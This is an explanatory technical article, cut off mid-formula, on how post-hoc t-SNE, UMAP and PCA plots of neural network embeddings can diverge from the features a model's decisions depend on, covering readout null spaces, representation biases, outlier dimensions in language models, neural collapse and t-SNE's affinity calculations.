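# Why post-hoc projections of neural network embeddings can drift from the features a model uses for its decisions, and how to detect the drift

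## What an embedding plot shows and what readers infer from it

An embedding plot is a scatter plot of numbers from inside a trained neural network. Each point stands for one input, such as a photograph or a medical scan, and points usually lie close together when the network has computed similar numbers for their inputs. Researchers draw these plots to see how a network has organised its data. Many also read them as evidence of how the network makes decisions, but this relies on assumptions they can't check by looking at the plot.

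In *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026) reviewed 136 papers that propose tools for visual data analysis. They found t-SNE and UMAP, two popular methods for flattening data into two dimensions, in 75 and 31 of them respectively. They note that analysts commonly judge how clearly classes separate in the picture to explain how a trained model tells those classes apart. In *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*, Cashman, Keller and colleagues (2025) counted 21,249 papers outside computer science that use dimensionality reduction, the general term for such flattening. They read 71 papers closely and found misinterpretation common, particularly in what people conclude from the finished picture.

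### How the plot is made

A classifier passes an input through a series of layers. Each layer turns one vector (a list of numbers) into another, and the last layer gives a score for every class. The class with the highest score is the model's prediction. To make an embedding plot, a researcher picks a layer, runs hundreds or thousands of inputs through the trained network, and records the vector that each input produces at that layer. This vector is the input's *embedding*.

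The plotted vector usually comes from a layer near the end of the network. *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), a paper on distinguishing real astronomical detections from artefacts, explains that the patterns relevant to the task should be strongest there. The length of the vector varies a lot. It has 16 numbers in a small cat-or-car network that Birchfield (2026) builds for teaching in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, 256 in a classifier of retinal scans in *CNN-Based Retinal OCT Classification* (2026), and 4,096 in *t-SNE visualization of CNN codes*, an older plot of 50,000 photographs.

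People cannot view 4,096 axes at once, so a method such as PCA, t-SNE or UMAP reduces each vector to two coordinates. The resulting two-dimensional layout is the *projection*. It is *post-hoc*, meaning that the researcher makes it after training and that changing or deleting it does not affect the model's predictions. The researcher colours the points after the method has placed them. In Birchfield's example, t-SNE received only the vectors, and the labels "cat" and "automobile" were used afterwards to colour the points.

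The part of the network after the chosen layer is the *readout*, which turns the embedding into class scores. For an input *x*, the network computes an embedding *z* = *h*(*x*), the readout computes scores *g*(*z*), and the prediction is the class with the largest score. The projection also starts from *z*, but it takes the whole collection of embeddings and assigns each a position in the plot. The plot and the prediction are therefore computed separately from the embedding, so any inference from one to the other is indirect.

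A *decision boundary* is the set of points at which the predicted class changes. For a network that separates signal from background with a single output between 0 and 1, *Interpreting the predictions of neural network classification* (2026) defines it as the set of inputs for which the output equals 0.5. With more classes, it is the set where two classes tie for the highest score. The boundary can be defined in input space or embedding space, since the readout gives scores to any vector of the right length. The projection has no decision boundary of its own, so the white space between two clusters is where the projection method placed no points, and the model has never assigned a class to it.

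*Input geometry* is the pattern of distances among the raw inputs, such as pixel distances between images. Two photos of the same car, taken at noon and at dusk, can differ more pixel by pixel than photos of a car and a cat on similar lawns. Training may remove this pattern from the embeddings or leave much of it in place.

The literature uses "embedding" in more than one sense, which can confuse readers. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich et al., 2025) uses it for the low-dimensional layout, as do many papers on t-SNE. *Embedding Projector* (Smilkov, Reif et al., 2016) defines an embedding as a map from inputs to points in space, but also calls the flattened coordinates "t-SNE embeddings". From here on, "embedding" always means the network's vector, and "projection" means the picture.

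### What the colours can answer

Most plots colour each point by its true label, the class that a person or a catalogue has given to the input. Such a plot shows whether inputs that people class together also lie together on the page. Colouring the points by the model's predicted label instead shows whether inputs that the model puts in the same class lie together.

Suppose a network trained to tell cats from cars has learned to sort photographs by background, grass or road. Its plot may show two tidy groups when the points are coloured by predicted label, but those colours can't reveal the model's errors. Recolouring the same points by true label shows these errors, because each car photographed on grass then appears as a car-coloured point in the cat group.

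Colouring an embedding plot by true labels does not involve the readout, the last layer that computes class scores. A researcher could remove that layer and draw exactly the same plot. The plot can therefore show that the embedding holds information about the classes, but not how the model uses that information.

Colouring the points by predicted label does reflect the readout, but only its final answer. The predicted class is a function of the embedding. If the readout is a single linear layer, as it often is, each predicted class fills one convex region of the embedding space (the straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it). So some grouping by colour is expected whatever the network has learned.

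For an accurate model, colouring the points by true label and by prediction gives nearly the same plot, and the few points that change colour are the model's errors. Birchfield asks readers, as an exercise, to recolour the cat-and-car plot by prediction and check whether the points on the wrong side are the ones the model gets wrong. *CNN-Based Retinal OCT Classification* similarly uses a second colouring to mark each prediction as right or wrong, and reports a larger share of errors where the classes seem to overlap. This ties position to the model's behaviour more directly than true labels can, although the paper makes the comparison by eye.

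### The step from picture to decision

When classes separate in an embedding plot, readers usually infer that the model decides by the features that separate them. The premise of this inference often goes unstated, but Zheng, Helian and colleagues (2026) state it in *Investigation of cardinality classification for bacterial colony counting using explainable artificial intelligence*. They plot the output of the final fully connected layer because it "contains the features the network uses for decision-making". *Understanding Generalization, Robustness, and Interpretability in Low-Capacity Neural Networks* (2025) takes the separation of handwritten fours and nines into two t-SNE clusters as confirmation that the network has learned a powerful internal representation for classification.

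Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) give a fuller example from astronomy in *LUNCH*. They trained a network to sort short bursts of high-energy radiation, recorded by a monitor on the Fermi space telescope, into five classes: gamma-ray bursts, solar flares, flares from magnetars, gamma-ray flashes from the Earth's atmosphere, and particle events. The best version correctly classified 97.23% of test events. They took the vectors from the layer before the final classifier, tried a wide range of UMAP settings, and published a projection in which the predicted classes form distinct clusters. They conclude in the abstract: "Feature visualization reveals well-separated class clusters, confirming physical interpretability."

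The case for LUNCH does not depend on the plot, since its accuracy was measured separately. Zhang and colleagues also used Grad-CAM, which marks the parts of an input that most influence a class score, and found that the marked times and energies fit what physicists know about each kind of event. The projection adds less to this evidence than the abstract suggests. Its points are labelled with the model's predictions, so it indicates that events the model classes alike have similar vectors. The clusters do not show whether the similarity lies in the duration of a burst, its spectrum or some quirk of the detector.

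The same figure shows how easily one layout can be read in different ways. Events that the telescope's standard software could not classify with confidence lie mostly between the clusters. In their results section, Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that such events are largely hybrids of known types rather than new phenomena. In the discussion, they infer from the same position that the events may be hybrids or fundamentally new. Manual inspection did turn up events with hybrid features, which supports the hybrid reading better than their place in the layout does.

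Some researchers make more limited claims about their projections. *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* presents its projection as a global probe of the representation and states explicitly that it is not a full account of the model's internal computations.

### Four links that have to hold

**From input to embedding.** For the plot to explain a decision, the decision has to pass through the plotted vector, *z*. It does in an ordinary network with a single path to the class scores, so whatever the readout uses must be somewhere in *z*. This is less clear for ensembles, which combine several networks into one prediction. The real-or-artefact study plots the vectors of only the first network in each ensemble, so its plot leaves out the other members' contribution.

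The embedding may also contain much that the readout never uses, including remains of the input geometry. Birchfield's comparison of a trained and an untrained network hints at this. In the trained network's projection, 78% of points had a nearest neighbour of the same true class. For the untrained network, which had random weights, the figure was about 62%, compared with about 50% expected by chance for two equally common classes. The untrained network had learned nothing from labels, so if the excess over chance is more than noise, it came from the images themselves. A fair part of the agreement in a trained network's plot could have the same origin.

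**From embedding to distances.** Methods such as t-SNE and UMAP work from the distances between vectors. These distances reflect the model's decisions only if distant vectors differ in ways that affect the readout and close vectors are nearly interchangeable to it. Euclidean distance weights every coordinate equally and the readout does not, so distant vectors can lead to the same decision and close vectors to different ones.

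**From distances to layout.** A two-dimensional layout cannot in general reproduce the distances among points that have hundreds of coordinates, and every layout distorts some of them. The reader's inference requires only that the feature it relies on, such as a gap between two classes, existed before the projection. However, the 2026 review of 136 papers rates t-SNE and UMAP as suitable for finding clusters but not for judging how far apart classes are, which the usual inference depends on.

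People see nearby points in a plot as similar and points in separate areas as distinct. De Bodt and colleagues argue that these plots are both useful and disputed because this impression is immediate, and it is hard to dismiss even when it is misleading. They consider the plots good for generating hypotheses, which researchers should then test by other means.

A reader who sees two clusters still has to infer what separates them, because the legend gives only the class names. Birchfield describes a case where the obvious answer would be badly wrong. He put a small white square in the top-left corner of every automobile picture in a training set and never on a cat. The model scored 98.0% on test images with the marker and 63.0% on images without it. He leaves the projection of this model as an exercise, but with 98% of the marked images on the right side of the decision boundary, a plot of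 them would quite possibly show two clean groups. The legend would label these "cat" and "automobile", with nothing to indicate that the model had relied mostly on the white square.

### Drift, and its two directions

*Drift* here means the gap between the structure a projection shows and the features the model's decision depends on. Engineers often use the word for changes in data or models over time, but drift in this sense can exist as soon as someone draws the plot, even if the model and its inputs never change. The plot can show structure that the decision doesn't depend on or leave out features that it does.

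An embedding plot can show structure that does not affect the model's decision. In the retinal plot, scans with choroidal neovascularisation, an abnormal growth of blood vessels under the retina, fall into three partly overlapping groups. The network has one output for the condition, and if it gives that answer in all three groups, the differences between them do not affect the predicted class. The plot is therefore not evidence that the network's decision distinguishes three forms of the disease, as a reader might infer. The groups may still exist in the original embedding space. Jeon, Kuo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Classes are Not Clusters* that a single labelled class can form several clusters there, before any projection. But the groups may equally be a product of the layout.

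A projection can also hide structure that the model uses to decide, because a decision boundary can run through a dense group of points without leaving a visible gap. In one experiment, Zheng and colleagues trained a network to count the bacterial colonies in an image of a clump, using equal numbers of images from every class. In both PCA and t-SNE projections of these training images, the clumps of three, four, five and six colonies overlap, "almost forming a single cluster". Yet the network classified roughly four in five of these images correctly. Its F1 scores for the four classes were between 0.78 and 0.87, where F1 combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

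On images it had not trained on, the same network did far worse on these classes, with F1 scores from 0.28 to 0.52, and it mostly confused neighbouring counts. This supports Zheng and colleagues' main conclusion that the clumps look too much alike. The support comes from the table of errors rather than the projections, which look much the same for the training images, where the network could tell most of the clumps apart, and for the new ones, where it often could not.

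## Why distance between embeddings differs from influence on the decision

A projection that preserved every distance between embeddings could still mislead, because those distances can be a poor guide to what the model's decision depends on. This is easiest to see in a classifier with a single linear readout layer, because one can count the directions that affect its decision.

### Directions that cannot change the prediction

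Take a network with 10 classes and embeddings of 512 numbers. Its readout computes the class scores as *g*(*z*) = *Wz* + *c*, where *W* is a table of weights with one row per class and *c* is a list of 10 constants. Class *i* gets the score *w*ᵢ · *z* + *c*ᵢ, with *w*ᵢ standing for its row of the table. It beats class *j* when

(*w*ᵢ − *w*ⱼ) · *z* + (*c*ᵢ − *c*ⱼ) > 0.

The prediction therefore depends on the embedding only through the difference vectors *w*ᵢ − *w*ⱼ. Ten classes make 45 pairs, but subtracting row 1 from each of the other nine rows gives nine vectors that are enough to build all 45, because any remaining difference is one of these nine minus another. So at most 9 independent directions in the embedding space can affect which class the model predicts, and at least 503 cannot. These other directions make up the null space. Adding a vector from the null space to an embedding,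 however long, leaves the predicted class unchanged. It also leaves the class probabilities unchanged, since the usual formula for them (softmax) depends only on differences between scores.

Euclidean distance weights all 512 directions equally. The squared distance between two embeddings is the sum of a part from the 9 relevant directions and a part from the other 503. If embeddings varied by the same amount in every direction, the relevant part would make up 9/512 of the average squared distance, or less than 2%. Real embeddings vary unevenly, so the relevant share can be much higher or lower. Anyone with the weights can calculate it by splitting the embeddings into the two parts and comparing their variances.

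The null space rarely lines up with individual neurons. Most neurons have some weight in the readout, so a researcher can't find the irrelevant directions by looking for unused neurons. Even within the 9 relevant directions, distance is an imperfect guide to influence on the decision. An embedding near the decision boundary changes class after a short step across it, while one far from the boundary can move a long way and keep its class.

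### Layers further from the output

If a researcher plots an earlier layer, the readout includes all the layers after it and is no longer linear, so the argument holds only locally. Close to any one embedding, a typical readout is almost linear, and at most 9 directions affect the score differences. These directions can differ from one embedding to another. Over a whole dataset they may span all 512 dimensions, and then no direction is safe to discard for every input.

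The Llama language models apply a simple nonlinearity just before computing their scores. They rescale the final vector to a fixed length, then apply a linear layer (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026, *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*). Moving an embedding straight away from the origin therefore changes its distance to other embeddings but not the model's scores. This irrelevant direction differs between embeddings because it is the direction in which each one points.

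The count of 9 and 503 does not carry over to language models either. These models predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word), so every token in the vocabulary is a class. A vocabulary usually has tens of thousands of tokens while the embedding has a few thousand numbers, so the difference vectors can span the whole space. Some directions may still matter little to such a model, but we can only find out by experiment.

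### The three-coordinate example

In the following constructed example, the distance between embeddings has almost no relation to the model's decision. Suppose a network produces embeddings with three coordinates, (*s*, *a*, *b*), for 500 inputs. The first coordinate, *s*, is +1 or −1 at random, and the other two are the coordinates of a random point in a square with sides of length 1,000. The readout predicts class 1 when *s* is positive and class 2 when it is negative. Only *s* affects the prediction, so the *a* and *b* directions lie in the readout's null space.

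For *n* points scattered over an area *A*, the average distance to the nearest neighbour is roughly half the square root of *A*/*n*. Here that is about 22, and the squared distances between nearest neighbours are typically several hundred. The coordinate *s* adds 4 to the squared distance between points of different classes and nothing to the squared distance between points of the same class. It can therefore change a point's nearest neighbour only if the two closest candidates are almost equally distant. On average, it does so for fewer than one of the 500 points.

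A plot of *a* and *b* alone would therefore preserve nearly all neighbours and score very well on the usual measures of projection quality. PCA, which keeps the directions of greatest variance, would produce almost the same plot, because *a* and *b* each have a variance of about 83,000 and *s* has a variance of 1. Coloured by predicted class, the 500 points would look randomly mixed across a square, even though the model is perfectly accurate, because the plot leaves out *s*, the feature that decides every prediction.

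If the layer before the embedding multiplies *s* by 1,000 and the readout divides it by 1,000, the model still makes the same prediction for every input. But the two classes now lie 2,000 apart, further than any two points within the same class, and PCA would show two clean groups. So we can't infer from the predictions which geometry the embedding has.

### One function, many geometries

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, determine exactly how much freedom of this kind a two-layer linear network has. The network computes its output as *W*₂*W*₁*x*, and the hidden vector *W*₁*x* serves as the embedding. For any invertible matrix *Q*, replacing *W*₁ with *QW*₁ and *W*₂ with *W*₂*Q*⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged. But *Q* can stretch and shear the hidden vectors, which changes the distances among them, as multiplying *s* by 1,000 did.

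Braun and colleagues derive formulas for every setting of the weights that reaches the lowest possible training error. Across most of these settings, the hidden vectors can take almost any arrangement. In a task that required the network to place items in a hierarchy of categories, they found weights that solved the task perfectly while the items' hidden vectors formed the shape of an elephant.

This freedom disappears if the weights of both layers are jointly as small as possible. The hidden vectors are then fixed up to rotation and reflection, which don't change distances. The same holds if the hidden vectors and the readout weights are jointly as small as possible. In the first case, the similarities between hidden vectors reflect both the hierarchy that the network had to learn and the statistics of the inputs, while in the second they follow the hierarchy. Distances in such networks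 therefore do carry information about the task.

Braun and colleagues prove that, in the linear networks they study, robustness to noise in the weights forces a network into a task-specific geometry, but low error on new data and robustness to noisy inputs do not. So, at least in these networks, a good test score does not guarantee that the distances in an embedding plot mean anything.

They also trained a nonlinear network with 1,024 hidden neurons on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and then adjusted its weights until the activations for 1,024 training images together looked like a picture of two elephants. The network still predicted the same class for every image in the training set. Some simpler changes preserve the output for every possible input, such as adding hidden neurons whose outgoing weights are all zero. These neurons contribute to every distance between embeddings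 but can't affect any score.

The elephant pattern came from a deliberate adjustment. Before it, the same digit network's hidden activations were organised by class, and Braun and colleagues note that ordinary training may favour solutions with small weights. Their result shows that one cannot infer the geometry of a network's activations from its behaviour, but it doesn't establish how far the two diverge in unadjusted networks.

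### What training gives the most room

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) tested whether training gives the most room in the embedding to whatever the outputs depend on. They trained networks to compute two features at once from a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of one entry, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four others was odd. The remaining entries were noise. Each feature had its own output, so both mattered equally to what the network did. The networks learned both perfectly, including on new inputs.

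The embeddings did not reflect this equality. Lampinen and colleagues measured how much of the variance in the second-to-last layer each feature linearly explained. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a later discussion of the same experiments, reports that the easy feature explained over 50% and the hard one only around 5%. A PCA plot of the layer showed two clusters that matched the easy feature, with both values of the hard feature mixed inside each. Someone who saw only the plot would think the network was doing something much simpler than it was.

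With one easy feature in the task, the hard feature was somewhat easier to see with t-SNE than with PCA. Lampinen and colleagues attribute this to t-SNE's nonlinearity and its emphasis on neighbours. Once they added enough easy features, these formed very clear clusters in the t-SNE plots as well, and the hard feature was again difficult to find.

They also checked that the network used the directions they had measured. For each feature, they computed the vector that separates "present" from "absent" and added it to or subtracted it from the embeddings. This flipped the network's answer about that feature for every input. The answer about the other feature changed only when they pushed extremely far along the hard direction. Flipping answers about the hard feature took a smaller shift than flipping answers about the easy one, even though the hard feature hardly affected the distances between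 embeddings.

The easy feature accounts for more of the variance in the embeddings partly because networks learn it first. Its share keeps growing long after the network has learned it. When Lampinen and colleagues trained a network on the hard feature first, the gap in variance narrowed, but the easy feature still accounted for more.

The rest of the gap is related to the number of ways a network can compute a feature. It can represent a linear feature in essentially one way, but it can build a nonlinear one from different intermediate steps. For example, "exactly one of X and Y" is equivalent to both "X or Y, but not both" and "X without Y, or Y without X". A network may spread its work over several such steps, so that little of the variance follows the final answer. To allow for this, Lampinen and colleagues counted all variance that depended on any pattern of the hard feature's four inputs.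 This did not close the gap by itself, but it did when combined with training on the hard feature first. In some cases, the hard feature then accounted for slightly more variance than the easy one.

The variance a feature took up also depended on factors other than difficulty. Features present in 10% of the training examples took up less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%. In transformers, the type of network behind current language models, features that the model had to report earlier in its output tended to take up more variance than those it reported later.

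There were exceptions. Networks trained with both the Adam algorithm and dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, slightly favoured the hard feature at moderate dropout rates. Residual networks that classified the colour, texture and shape of single objects gave the most variance to shape, although they learned colour more easily. The largest structure in a plot is therefore not always the easiest feature to learn. These were also small networks on artificial tasks, which made it possible to know that both features mattered equally. In a real classifier, nobody knows in advance how much each feature matters, and variance alone can't establish it.

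### Rogue dimensions in language models

In language models, a handful of individual coordinates can dominate the distances. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, examined BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, which were standard models at the time and are now mostly of historical interest. Each describes a token with 768 numbers per layer. Researchers usually compared these vectors by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them, which is a sum with one term for each coordinate:

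cos(*u*, *v*) = Σᵢ *u*ᵢ*v*ᵢ / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖).

Timkey and van Schijndel measured how much each coordinate contributed to the average similarity between randomly chosen tokens. In the later layers, one to five coordinates, which they called *rogue dimensions*, dominated this average. In layer 11 of XLNet, a single coordinate contributed more than 99% of it.

A high average similarity could be harmless. A coordinate with the same large value for every token makes all tokens look alike under cosine similarity but cancels out of Euclidean distance. The coordinate matters for a plot if it determines which tokens are *more* similar than others. Timkey and van Schijndel tested this by removing the most dominant coordinate, recomputing all similarities, and measuring how much of the variation in the original similarities the new ones explained. This measure, *r*², would be 1 if nothing had changed.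 It was 0.046 for layer 11 of BERT and 0.028 for layer 12 of XLNet, so removing one coordinate out of 768 almost completely changed which tokens counted as similar. The change was smaller in the last layer of GPT-2, where *r*² was 0.819 after one removal and 0.232 after three. Timkey and van Schijndel reached similar conclusions with Euclidean distance.

They then tested whether these coordinates affected the models' predictions as much as they affected the similarities. They set one coordinate at a time to zero, an operation known as ablation, and measured how much the predicted word probabilities changed. In GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing the rogue dimensions that dominated similarity barely changed the predictions. The mismatch was milder in BERT, and across the models rogue dimensions often had more effect than an average coordinate. But they still affected the predictions far less than their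 effect on the distances would suggest. The values of the rogue dimensions tended to depend on whether a token was a full stop or the first token in the text.

Standardising the coordinates was a simple and fairly effective remedy. It means subtracting each coordinate's average and dividing by its standard deviation, so that all coordinates vary equally. In nearly all layers, this made the similarities agree better with people's judgements of which words are alike. This is evidence that the distances improved, but it does not show that they reflect the model's decisions.

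Standardising would also fix the three-coordinate example. The two classes would be 2 units apart, with typical neighbours within a class only about 0.1 apart. But it works there because the deciding feature happens to be a single coordinate with a small variance. Standardising does not use the readout, so it enlarges a small coordinate whether or not that coordinate affects the scores.

### Outlier dimensions in newer models

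Newer models have the same problem to very different degrees. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) compares 19 models that turn text into vectors, with up to seven billion parameters. In nine of them, one coordinate accounted for more than 1% of the total variance. For these nine, similarity measures that limit the influence of large coordinates matched human ratings and labels better than cosine did, by an average of 0.055 in rank correlation. For the other ten, the average gain was 0.001. Most models trained specifically to compare texts were in this second group, while plain language models such as Qwen2.5-7B were mostly in the first. When Parupudi removed the dominant directions from the affected models' embeddings, cosine similarity recovered most of the lost performance.

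A PCA plot of such a model can also leave out the information that identifies a text's language. In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) found that two directions held 98% of the variance at certain layers of the multilingual models Qwen3, SmolLM3 and the larger versions of BLOOM. They trained a linear classifier to tell from the vectors which of ten languages a text was in. The classifier did no better than chance when given only those two directions, but was right 96% to 99% of the time when given all the others.

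So a two-dimensional PCA plot of these layers would keep 98% of the variance but show nothing about the language of the text. The classifier shows that this information is present, but not that the model uses it. Still, a model can hardly continue a French sentence in French without using it somewhere.

Dominant coordinates are not just noise. In *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) searched the last layer of eight language models for outlier dimensions, which they define as coordinates with extreme values for at least half of all inputs. Each model had between 4 and 38 of these, out of several thousand coordinates. The researchers set all of a model's outlier dimensions to zero and measured how often the model still predicted the next token correctly.

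| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy of full model | Accuracy without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| pythia-12b | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% |
| mistral-7b | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% |
| llama-8b | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% |
| olmo2-13b | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% |
| qwen-14b | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% |
| stable-12b | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% |
| opt-13b | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% |
| gemma-9b | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% |

Removing the outlier dimensions made six of the eight models clearly worse, whereas removing the same number of random coordinates never made any model more than 0.1% worse. In most of the models, the outlier dimensions raised the scores of very common tokens such as "the", which is a sensible default when a model has little other information.

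This result is compatible with the 2021 result because the two experiments tested different things. Timkey and van Schijndel selected coordinates by their contribution to similarity and removed them one at a time. Macocco and colleagues used different models, selected coordinates by their typical size, and removed them all together. OPT and Gemma have outlier dimensions but barely depend on them, so whether large coordinates matter has to be checked for each model.

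A model may need a coordinate that does little to distinguish inputs. If the coordinate has nearly the same value for every input, it acts like a constant in the readout. Setting it to zero would damage the predictions, even though differences along it would explain none of them. Replacing each value with the coordinate's average instead would be a fairer test of whether the differences matter.

Language models have something close to such constants in their middle layers. *Massive activations* are enormous values in a few coordinates of a few tokens' vectors. Sun and colleagues found that early layers of the Llama and Qwen models add these values and late layers cancel them. In between, the values make the affected tokens' vectors nearly constant and so function like built-in parameters of the model. A plot of all token vectors from a middle layer would probably put these few tokens far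 from everything else.

Massive activations also affect the geometry of the whole layer. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) measured the entropy of the token vectors in LLaMA3 8B, which reflects how widely they spread over different directions. Blocking the massive activations kept the entropy at about 0.5 bits, while without the intervention it fell to 0.02 bits.

Researchers disagree to some extent about whether models need these values. Sun and colleagues found that changing the network's design can suppress them with no loss in language modelling. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes a model with a separate, protected channel for its answer. Massive activations still appeared in whichever representation the model produced its output from, and the paper presents this as evidence that they serve a function. The two findings are compatible,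 because a trained model may rely on massive activations even though a differently designed one could do without them.

### How training can narrow the gap

Ordinary classifiers have a tendency that gives some reason to trust distances between their embeddings. When training continues after the network classifies every training example correctly, the embeddings within each class tend to draw together around their average. Papyan, Han and Donoho described this in 2020 and called it *neural collapse*. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) summarises the full form as one in which variation within classes vanishes, the class averages form a regular simplex (a shape whose corners are all equally far apart), and the weights of the linear readout line up with those averages.

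For 10 classes, the simplex occupies exactly 9 dimensions. Because the readout weights line up with it, only those 9 directions can affect the prediction. The embeddings no longer vary in the other 503, so those directions don't contribute to distance. Two training examples are then at the same point if they belong to the same class and a fixed distance apart if they don't, so the distance between them depends only on whether the model predicts the same class for both.

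After full collapse, all pairs of classes are equally far apart, so the distances don't show which classes the model treats as similar. A two-dimensional plot can hold only three equidistant points, so a plot of ten classes must show some pairs as closer than others, whatever projection method is used. The distances also don't show which input features the model used, since a network that relied on Birchfield's white square could collapse as completely as one that recognises wheels.

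Collapse is also rarely complete. A common measure divides the variance within classes by the variance between them, so smaller values mean more collapse. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) points out that in the original 2020 experiments this ratio was about 0.0001 for MNIST, but above 1 for a reduced version of ImageNet, a much harder collection of photographs. The ImageNet embeddings therefore varied more within classes than between them. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, looked for collapse in image and text classifiers on four common benchmarks and found that it did not seem to occur within the usual length of training.

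Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, trained several kinds of network on five image datasets and continued training after the networks made no errors on the training images. The variation among embeddings of the same class often shrank almost to nothing on the training images, but never did on the test images, for any combination of network and dataset. With more training images, the test embeddings became more tightly grouped, while the training embeddings became less so.

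Hui and colleagues explain why full collapse on new data would be surprising. Suppose a network is trained only to tell animals from objects, using images of five kinds of animal and five kinds of object. If every new image landed on one of two points, its embedding would show only whether it was an animal or an object. Five kinds would share each point, so no classifier using the embeddings could name the right kind more than 20% of the time. Trained networks keep more information than that, so the embeddings of new inputs still vary in ways that the decision does not depend on.

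The gap between training and test data is smaller when the problem is easy. *Neural Collapse Beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* (2025) proves that, if a linear boundary can separate the classes with a margin, training produces collapse on the training set and a test error that shrinks towards zero as the training set grows. For harder problems there is no such guarantee. An embedding plot of training examples will then tend to make distance look more meaningful than it is for the inputs the model receives in use, and a plot of held-out examples gives a fairer picture.

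The choice of layer also matters. In a small digit classifier with three hidden layers, Hui and colleagues saw the last hidden layer collapse first and furthest, the second later and less, and the first least. *Flat oceans* (2026) similarly finds that the strength of the effect depends on the layer and on the activation function, the nonlinear step that each neuron applies. If someone plots an earlier layer to see how a decision forms, the distances in the plot are therefore less closely aligned with that decision, and the readout from that layer need not depend on any fixed set of 9 directions.

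## How t-SNE and UMAP compute positions

t-SNE and UMAP both work out which embeddings are close neighbours and then arrange points in the plane so that neighbours end up near each other. In the formulas below, *n* is the number of inputs in the plot, *z*ᵢ is the embedding of input *i*, and *y*ᵢ is its position in the plane.

### Affinities in t-SNE

Van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, developed t-SNE from an older method called stochastic neighbor embedding, or SNE. The first step turns the distances from each point into probabilities, called affinities. The affinity of point *j* as seen from point *i* is

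*p*(*j*|*i*) = exp(−‖*z*ᵢ − *z*ⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖*z*ᵢ − *z*ₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²),

where ‖·‖ is Euclidean distance and the sum runs over every point *k* except *i*. Affinity falls with distance along a Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve, and the affinities seen from *i* add up to 1. The bandwidth σᵢ sets how quickly the curve falls, and each point has its own.

The user sets the bandwidths indirectly by choosing a *perplexity*, and the software searches for the σᵢ that gives each point's affinities that perplexity. The perplexity is 2 to the power *H*, where *H* = −Σⱼ *p*(*j*|*i*) log₂ *p*(*j*|*i*) is the entropy of the affinities. A point whose affinities are spread evenly over 30 others has a perplexity of 30, so perplexity works as an effective number of neighbours. Van der Maaten and Hinton give 5 to 50 as typical values, and most current software uses 30 by default.

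Suppose point *i* has three other points around it, at distances 1, 2 and 3, and the target perplexity is 2. The search ends at a bandwidth of σᵢ ≈ 1.156. The three Gaussian terms are then 0.688, 0.224 and 0.034, and dividing each by their sum gives affinities of 0.727, 0.236 and 0.036. Their entropy is 1 bit, so the perplexity is 2, as required. If the distances were 10, 20 and 30, the search would end at a bandwidth ten times larger and the affinities would be the same.

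Two points can see each other differently. An isolated point may have *j* as its nearest neighbour while *j* sits in a dense group and has many closer ones. t-SNE therefore combines the two views into one symmetric affinity,

*p*ᵢⱼ = (*p*(*j*|*i*) + *p*(*i*|*j*)) / 2*n*.

This also guarantees that each point's affinities add up to more than 1/(2*n*), however remote the point is. Otherwise, an outlier would have almost no affinity to any other point, and its position on the map would have little effect on the objective that the method minimizes.

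Current software sets the affinity to zero for pairs that aren't near neighbours, usually keeping three times as many neighbours as the perplexity. The exact values of the remaining affinities matter little. Böhm, Berens and Kobak (2020), in *Attraction-Repulsion Spectrum in Neighbor Embeddings*, gave each point the same affinity with all of its 15 nearest neighbours and got almost the same t-SNE layout of the MNIST digits. The layout therefore depends mostly on which embeddings are near neighbours.

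### From affinities to positions

t-SNE also needs a measure of similarity in the plane. It uses

*w*ᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + ‖*y*ᵢ − *y*ⱼ‖²)  and  *q*ᵢⱼ = *w*ᵢⱼ / *Z*,

where *Z* is the sum of *w* over all pairs. This is the Student t-distribution that gives t-SNE its "t", and it falls off much more slowly than a Gaussian. Two points have to be 9.95 units apart before *w* drops to 0.01. With the Gaussian exp(−*d*²) that SNE used, 2.15 units would be enough.

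Van der Maaten and Hinton chose the slower curve because points at a moderate distance in the embedding space can't all fit at a moderate distance in the plane. Doubling the radius of a ball in ten dimensions multiplies its volume by 1,024, but doubling the radius of a disc multiplies its area by only 4. In SNE, many small attractive forces pulled these points together in the middle and closed the gaps between natural clusters. The slower curve lets t-SNE place them much further apart. This deliberate stretching of moderate distances is part of why its clusters look so distinct.

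The positions should make each *q*ᵢⱼ as close as possible to the corresponding *p*ᵢⱼ. t-SNE measures the mismatch with the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

*C* = Σ *p*ᵢⱼ log(*p*ᵢⱼ / *q*ᵢⱼ),

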